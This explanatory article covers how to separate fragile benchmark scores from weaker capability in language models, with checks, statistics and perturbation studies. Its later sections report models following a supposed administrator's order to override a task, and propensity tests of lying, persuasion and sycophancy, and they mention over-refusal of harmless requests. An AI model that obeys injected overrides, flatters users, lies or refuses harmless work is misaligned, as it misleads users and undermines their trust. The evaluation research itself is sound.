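| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6 |

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds the model's score to 98% and calls the benchmark saturated. The software company Vellum reproduces the more exact figures from OpenAI's results.

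Part of the rise between the two halves of the table may come from the corrections. A model that correctly solves a problem with a wrong answer key gets no credit, as with the river crossing with six pairs and three seats. The corrections don't affect the rise from 13% to 38%, because both models worked on the original set. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in the run that produced its score, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved about 18 of the 48.

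Leaked solutions are unlikely to have driven the FrontierMath gains before Astra, though the suspicion is reasonable because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has 28 of the 48 original problems with their solutions. Epoch AI holds back the other 20. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the held-back problems and 25% of the shared ones. The difference isn't statistically significant, but memorised solutions would have favoured the shared problems. Epoch AI's earlier *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a similar pattern for GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight problems in two runs, five of them held back. Neither comparison covers Astra.

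Tier 4 problems require proofs as long as they did in 2025, and a rubric would give them the same ratings. An item response fit that included only the models of 2025 would place nearly every problem far above their abilities and barely separate the problems by difficulty, because almost all the answers were wrong. The problems would be just as hard to separate in a fit that included only models like Astra, because almost all the answers are right. To track the change, researchers need models from both periods in one fit, or items of middling difficulty that link the two.

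The change also affects what a perturbed version of Tier 4 would show. A given shift in log-odds lowers accuracy most on problems that a model solves about half the time, so someone who tested each new model in turn could see fragility appear and then disappear, even if sensitivity to wording had stayed the same.

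## How to tell a fragile score from a weaker capability

A score is fragile if the model solves items in one form but fails them in another that asks the same thing. A model has a weaker capability if it fails items of that difficulty in any form. Both lead to low accuracy on variants, as can faulty variants and chance. Leaked answers can also make the original score too high. Researchers can separate these causes with seven checks. It makes sense to start with the quickest, because the problems they find sometimes explain the whole drop in accuracy.

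### Seven checks in order

| Check | Points to fragility | Points to weakness | Points to neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Have people solve the variants | People find them as easy as the originals, but the model fails them | People find them harder too | The key is wrong, or people can defend two answers |
| 2. Repeat the unchanged items | Answers differ more between wordings than between repeats | The model fails the same items in every repeat | Answers differ as much between repeats as between wordings |
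| 3. Compare the versions of each template | The model loses many templates and gains few | It fails both versions of most templates | The drop is small and its interval wide |
| 4. Add new items of known difficulty | The model solves new items as hard as the variants, but not the variants | It fails both | It does worse on new items as easy as the originals than on the originals themselves |
| 5. Remove auxiliary demands | The drop remains | The model still fails both versions | The drop disappears |
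| 6. Read the wrong solutions | They answer the original question or use a distracting detail | They break down at the same kind of step in both versions | The answer is right and the scorer missed it |
| 7. Vary form and difficulty together | The new form lowers the log-odds at every level | Accuracy on harder items is low in both forms | Scores are so close to 0% or 100% that they can hardly move |

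The validity audit comes first because the other checks are meaningless on variants with a wrong answer key. Generated variants are often faulty. In Golsefid's suite, automatic checks rejected 1,200 of 5,673, though some of those checks tested the strength of the change rather than whether it preserved the question's meaning.

Repeating the unchanged items shows how often answers change by chance. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, had four models answer questions from three benchmarks in seven wordings, five times per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, correctness differed more often between wordings than between repeats of the same wording. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen3 8B's repeats disagreed in 6.6% of cases and its answers to different wordings in 17.2%. Rewording clearly affected the answers here, but more than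 a third of the disagreement would have occurred without it. Even with greedy decoding, repeats disagreed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, so researchers shouldn't assume that this variation is close to zero, as Romanou and colleagues did for Brittlebench.

The comparison by template uses only the templates where the result changed. Suppose a model fails 12 of 100 templates it had passed and passes four it had failed, for a drop of eight points. If the change had no effect, each of the 16 switches would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in 13. Drawing a conclusion would therefore require more templates. With several variants per template, a mixed model can make the same comparison. If gains and losses cancel out but far outnumber those between repeated runs of the same questions, the model is still fragile, even though its average score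 hasn't changed.

To check difficulty, researchers need two sets of new items. One is as hard as the originals, to detect an inflated score, and the other is as hard as the variants, to test whether the AI model can work at that level. If nobody can write such items, researchers can add a measure of difficulty to the mixed model, as Długosz and colleagues did with the size of the numbers.

When removing auxiliary demands, researchers should give the same help on both versions. If a calculator raises both scores by ten points, the drop between them is unchanged, so arithmetic wasn't the cause. The form of the answer can also be an obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, discuss Hu and Frank's comparison of two grammar tests. One asked models which of two sentences was better English. Models often did better on the other, which compared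 the probabilities they gave to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about false-belief tests, where a model that can't reply in the required format may still favour the right completion. Millière and Rathkopf also count limited computation as an obstacle, so a model that had to answer at once should get a second attempt with room to write out its reasoning.

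Reading a model's wrong solutions can help explain a low score. Nwadike and colleagues argue that final answers alone reveal little about how a model reached them. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on his son says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) reports that models kept giving this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died. They were answering the original riddle, and a lack of medical or logical knowledge doesn't explain the mistake. Most errors are harder to classify, so it helps to have two readers classify them independently. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer.

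### Two models with nearly the same score on the variants

Varying both the form and the difficulty of questions can distinguish two models that score similarly on the variants. In this invented example, each difficulty level has 100 open-answer questions, so guessing does not affect the scores. Drops in accuracy are given in log-odds.

| Items | Model A, originals (%) | Model A, variants (%) | Fall | Model B, originals (%) | Model B, variants (%) | Fall |
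|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95 | 75 | 1.8 | 80 | 79 | 0.1 |
| Medium | 85 | 50 | 1.7 | 50 | 49 | 0.0 |
| Hard | 60 | 25 | 1.5 | 20 | 19 | 0.1 |
| Average | 80 | 50 | | 50 | 49 | |

B is the weaker model, but the variant scores alone don't show it, because A averages 50% and B 49%. B fails half the medium items and most of the hard ones in either form, and rewording makes almost no difference to its score. A does much better than B on the originals but loses nearly all of that lead on the variants.

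The new form affects A about equally at every difficulty level, lowering its log-odds by similar amounts. In percentage points, A loses more on medium and hard items than on easy ones, which can make it look more fragile on harder items. Difficulty also affects the two models about equally, since the log-odds fall by 2.5 for A and 2.8 for B between the easy and the hard originals.

B's results also partially check the variants. If the variants were harder for every solver, B should have lost accuracy too, especially on the medium items, where added difficulty lowers accuracy the most. If all the answers are treated as independent, B's average drop of one point has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so its true drop could be as large as eight points but is very unlikely to be 30. Still, the variants might add some work that B does well and A does badly, and only the human control and the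 removal of auxiliary demands would reveal that.

So far, A could be a strong model that depends on the form of the question, or a model of about B's strength that has memorised answers. Its scores don't show which. If the answers to 60% of the items at each level had leaked, a model with A's scores on the variants would score 90% on the easy originals, 80% on the medium ones and 70% on the hard ones. A actually scored 95%, 85% and 60%, but leaks of 80%, 70% and about 47% at those levels would produce these scores.

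Testing A on new matched items at each level, in the same plain form as the originals, would distinguish the two explanations. If A scores about 95%, 85% and 60%, its original score was sound and A is fragile. If it scores about 75%, 50% and 25%, the original score was inflated, the variants did not lower A's performance, and A is about as capable as B. Scores in between would mean both causes contributed.

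### Performance and competence

Psychologists face a similar problem when they study minds that can't easily show what they know. They distinguish between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines. Babies, for example, drop their toys because they control their hands poorly, not because they don't know that things fall. When researchers show them an object floating without support, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised.

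A fair test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, because an ape's vocal tract might be all that stops it from speaking. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone describes a similar result for image-recognition networks that had to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was still not clearly above chance after a million. Neither poor vision nor a restricted choice of answers could explain this, so the failure was good evidence about that kind of network. The seven checks follow the same logic, since a failure is stronger evidence of a missing ability once other obstacles have been removed.

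Some researchers would object that a model doesn't have a skill if it fails when the questions change slightly. Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate this with a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on everyone else's. The tutor would reasonably suspect cheating or memorised answers. Hergert and colleagues reason similarly about their questions on short lists and conclude that language models lack a crisp and robust concept of a set.

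Grzankowski and colleagues reply that we can infer a missing skill from a failure only if the missing skill explains the failure better than anything else does. Models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", but they receive the word in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", so the error is more like poor eyesight than poor counting. People also make isolated errors of this kind. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, even though they know the story is about Noah.

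A model can have a general method and still give wrong answers because of something it has memorised. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments in which a small network learned a general procedure for modular addition (the kind used on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2), but its accuracy on new sums stayed low until it lost the answers it had memorised earlier in training. If something similar happened in model A, it could have a sound method despite its errors on variants.

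The size of the failure matters too. The student scores at chance elsewhere, which requires no arithmetic skill. Model A still solves 75% of the easy variants, and the models Hergert and colleagues tested answered 98.6% of their questions correctly. These results are hard to explain if the models lack the skill altogether, but they are also strong evidence that the models don't always apply it.

Whether fragility counts against a skill therefore depends on the claim. If A's original score was sound, it is true that A can solve most medium items in a familiar form, and false that it can solve them in any form. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a score is evidence of capability only under a stated theory of what capability is. In the simplest theory they consider, the observed result on an item is

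observed result = underlying ability on the item + shift from the wording + chance

They assume that the shifts average zero over naturally occurring wordings. A's capability is then its average score over those wordings, so it depends on how people actually write. If 90% of real questions look like the originals and 10% like the variants, A would average 77% and B about 50%. If all of them look like the variants, A and B would have the same average. B would be the slightly better choice for someone who expects only easy questions in the variants' form.

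This definition is hard to apply because nobody knows the true distribution of wordings, and a benchmark usually has only one wording per question. Variants in which half the words contain typos are also a poor sample of what people write, so the average score on them measures tolerance of typos more than ordinary performance.

### Choosing a statistic for the decision

Once researchers have results for several wordings, they still have to choose how to combine them. Faghih and colleagues start from the share of wordings, a, in which a model gets an item right. If someone tries k wordings chosen at random, the chance of at least one success and the chance of success every time are

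Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

Reliable@k = average of aᵏ

If a model gets an item right in half its wordings, that item counts as 97% in the average for Access@5 (the chance of at least one correct answer in five tries) and 3% in the average for Reliable@5 (the chance that all five are correct).

For a dangerous capability, such as helping to write malware, the best result across wordings matters most, because someone who wants to misuse the model can rephrase and try again. Researchers use it to estimate the upper bound, although an untested prompt might do better. For expected use, the average over realistic wordings is the right figure. For safety-critical work, such as calculating drug doses, the worst result matters most, because users won't know which wordings fail.

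The example with four items in four wordings shows how much these figures can differ. The model solved three of the items in at least one wording, which makes its best result 75%, and one item in all four, which makes its worst result 25%. Its average was 44%. The best result also depends on whether we choose a wording for each item or one for the whole test. No single wording gave the model more than two correct answers, so its best result with one wording throughout is only 50%.

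Luck inflates the best result from several attempts. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses will get an item right at least once in five tries 76% of the time, so its best attempt means little. Researchers who want to report the best format for a whole benchmark should choose it on one half of the items and report its score on the other half. The worst result can miss failures when only a few wordings are tested. A model that succeeds on 90% of all possible wordings of a question will pass all five of a randomly chosen set 59% of the time.

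Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages. In 53% of the pairs, Access@5 (succeeding at least once in five attempts) and Reliable@5 (succeeding in all five) ranked the two models in opposite orders. Arithmetic explains part of this. For two attempts, the two figures add up to twice the average, so if two models have exactly the same average, the one with the higher Access@2 must have the lower Reliable@2. Most of the reversals were also small, and both gaps exceeded two points in only 11 pairs. But some were large enough to affect a decision. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B scored 10.0 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5, although their averages were almost identical.

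Running one prompt several times is a poor substitute for rewording it. When Faghih and colleagues tried five wordings once each instead of one wording five times, Access@5 was 1.1 to 9.7 points higher and Reliable@5 was 0.5 to 11.3 points lower. Repeating one wording would therefore have understated what a determined user could get from these models and overstated how dependable they were.

### How four models fail as changes grow stronger

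Golsefid's August 2026 study measures how failures develop as a change becomes more severe. Golsefid tested four models on the 100 GSM-Symbolic seed problems and ran each unchanged problem three times to establish a baseline. Each kind of change had five levels of severity. The table shows, in percent, the accuracy on the original problems and a score for the variants that gives more weight to the most heavily altered questions.

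| Model | Originals | Paraphrase | Typos and noise | Irrelevant sentences | Extra background | Conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 96.5 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 99.0 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 91.7 | 93.5 | 94.7 | 93.4 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3 | 86.7 | 85.3 | 68.3 | 64.8 | 69.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3 | 68.5 | 47.2 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 56.1 |

GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-mini resemble models A and B when the problem contains extra background. GPT-4o-mini leads by 17 points on the original problems but trails by 13 with the added background, while Phi-4-mini's score does not fall. Typos instead hurt Phi-4-mini more, lowering its score by 25 points and GPT-4o-mini's by four. Neither model is more robust to both changes, so anyone who calls a model fragile should specify the kind of change.

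Golsefid also reports a collapse point, the lowest severity at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's own baseline. GPT-4o-mini collapsed at the mildest level of irrelevant sentences, while o4-mini did not collapse under any change to wording, layout or background. A strong model can be much more sensitive than a weak one without collapsing, although Golsefid considers collapse points comparable between models because each is relative to the model's own baseline. To collapse, o4-mini has to fall from 98% to 78%, a shift of 2.6 logits, while Phi-4-mini only has to fall from 72% to 58%, a shift of 0.6.

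All four models' scores collapsed under conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion to a supposed administrator's order to override the task. These failures concern which instruction a model follows and are little evidence of how well it does arithmetic.

The models also had to recognise unanswerable questions. They flagged a missing fact in 92% to 95% of cases, far more often than the models in Paul and colleagues' Bangla test, which is another reason to suspect that test's scoring. When a question had an impossible premise, three of the models objected only 7% or 8% of the time and otherwise mostly did the arithmetic. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at arithmetic, objected 47% of the time. GPT-4o-mini graded all these replies, including its own, and Golsefid did not check its grades against human ones. Overall accuracy fell steeply at the highest level, which contains the impossible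 premises, but the five types of unanswerable question differ in kind, so the fall doesn't show a gradual loss of reasoning under growing stress.

### Rephrasing tests of misalignment

Some tests measure how a model tends to behave, such as whether it lies or flatters the user. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* calls such a tendency a propensity. More capability helps on every task that demands it, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. For example, a model can be so cautious that it refuses harmless requests, or so incautious that it helps with anything. These tests usually don't pose a problem to solve, so researchers don't have to separate fragility from task difficulty. They do have to distinguish bad tendencies from gaps in knowledge, since a false statement can be a lie or a mistake.

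A small exploratory project in 2026 rephrased the prompts of three such tests in 26 ways and tried them on 14 models. The tests covered honesty, attempts to persuade the user, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The results were very noisy. More capable models weren't consistently steadier, and deeper changes, such as a different tone, didn't consistently have larger effects than typos or layout changes.

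The design made small effects hard to detect. The tests of honesty and persuasion had only two base prompts each, and the team ran each rephrasing four times. If a model lies half the time, its score over eight runs (four for each prompt) has a standard error of about 18 points. Many models also scored near zero or one on the original prompts, which left little room for change in one direction.

The clearest effect was in the sycophancy test, where almost every model's score changed more between phrasings than between repeats of the same prompt. Presenting the situation as hypothetical consistently made models more sycophantic, and the effect was larger in less capable models, mainly a few older Llama models. But a hypothetical question may call for a different reply, since someone who asks what a supportive friend would say about a business plan hasn't quite asked for an honest opinion of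 it. Researchers would need people to judge whether both versions should get the same response before calling such a change a sign of unstable values.
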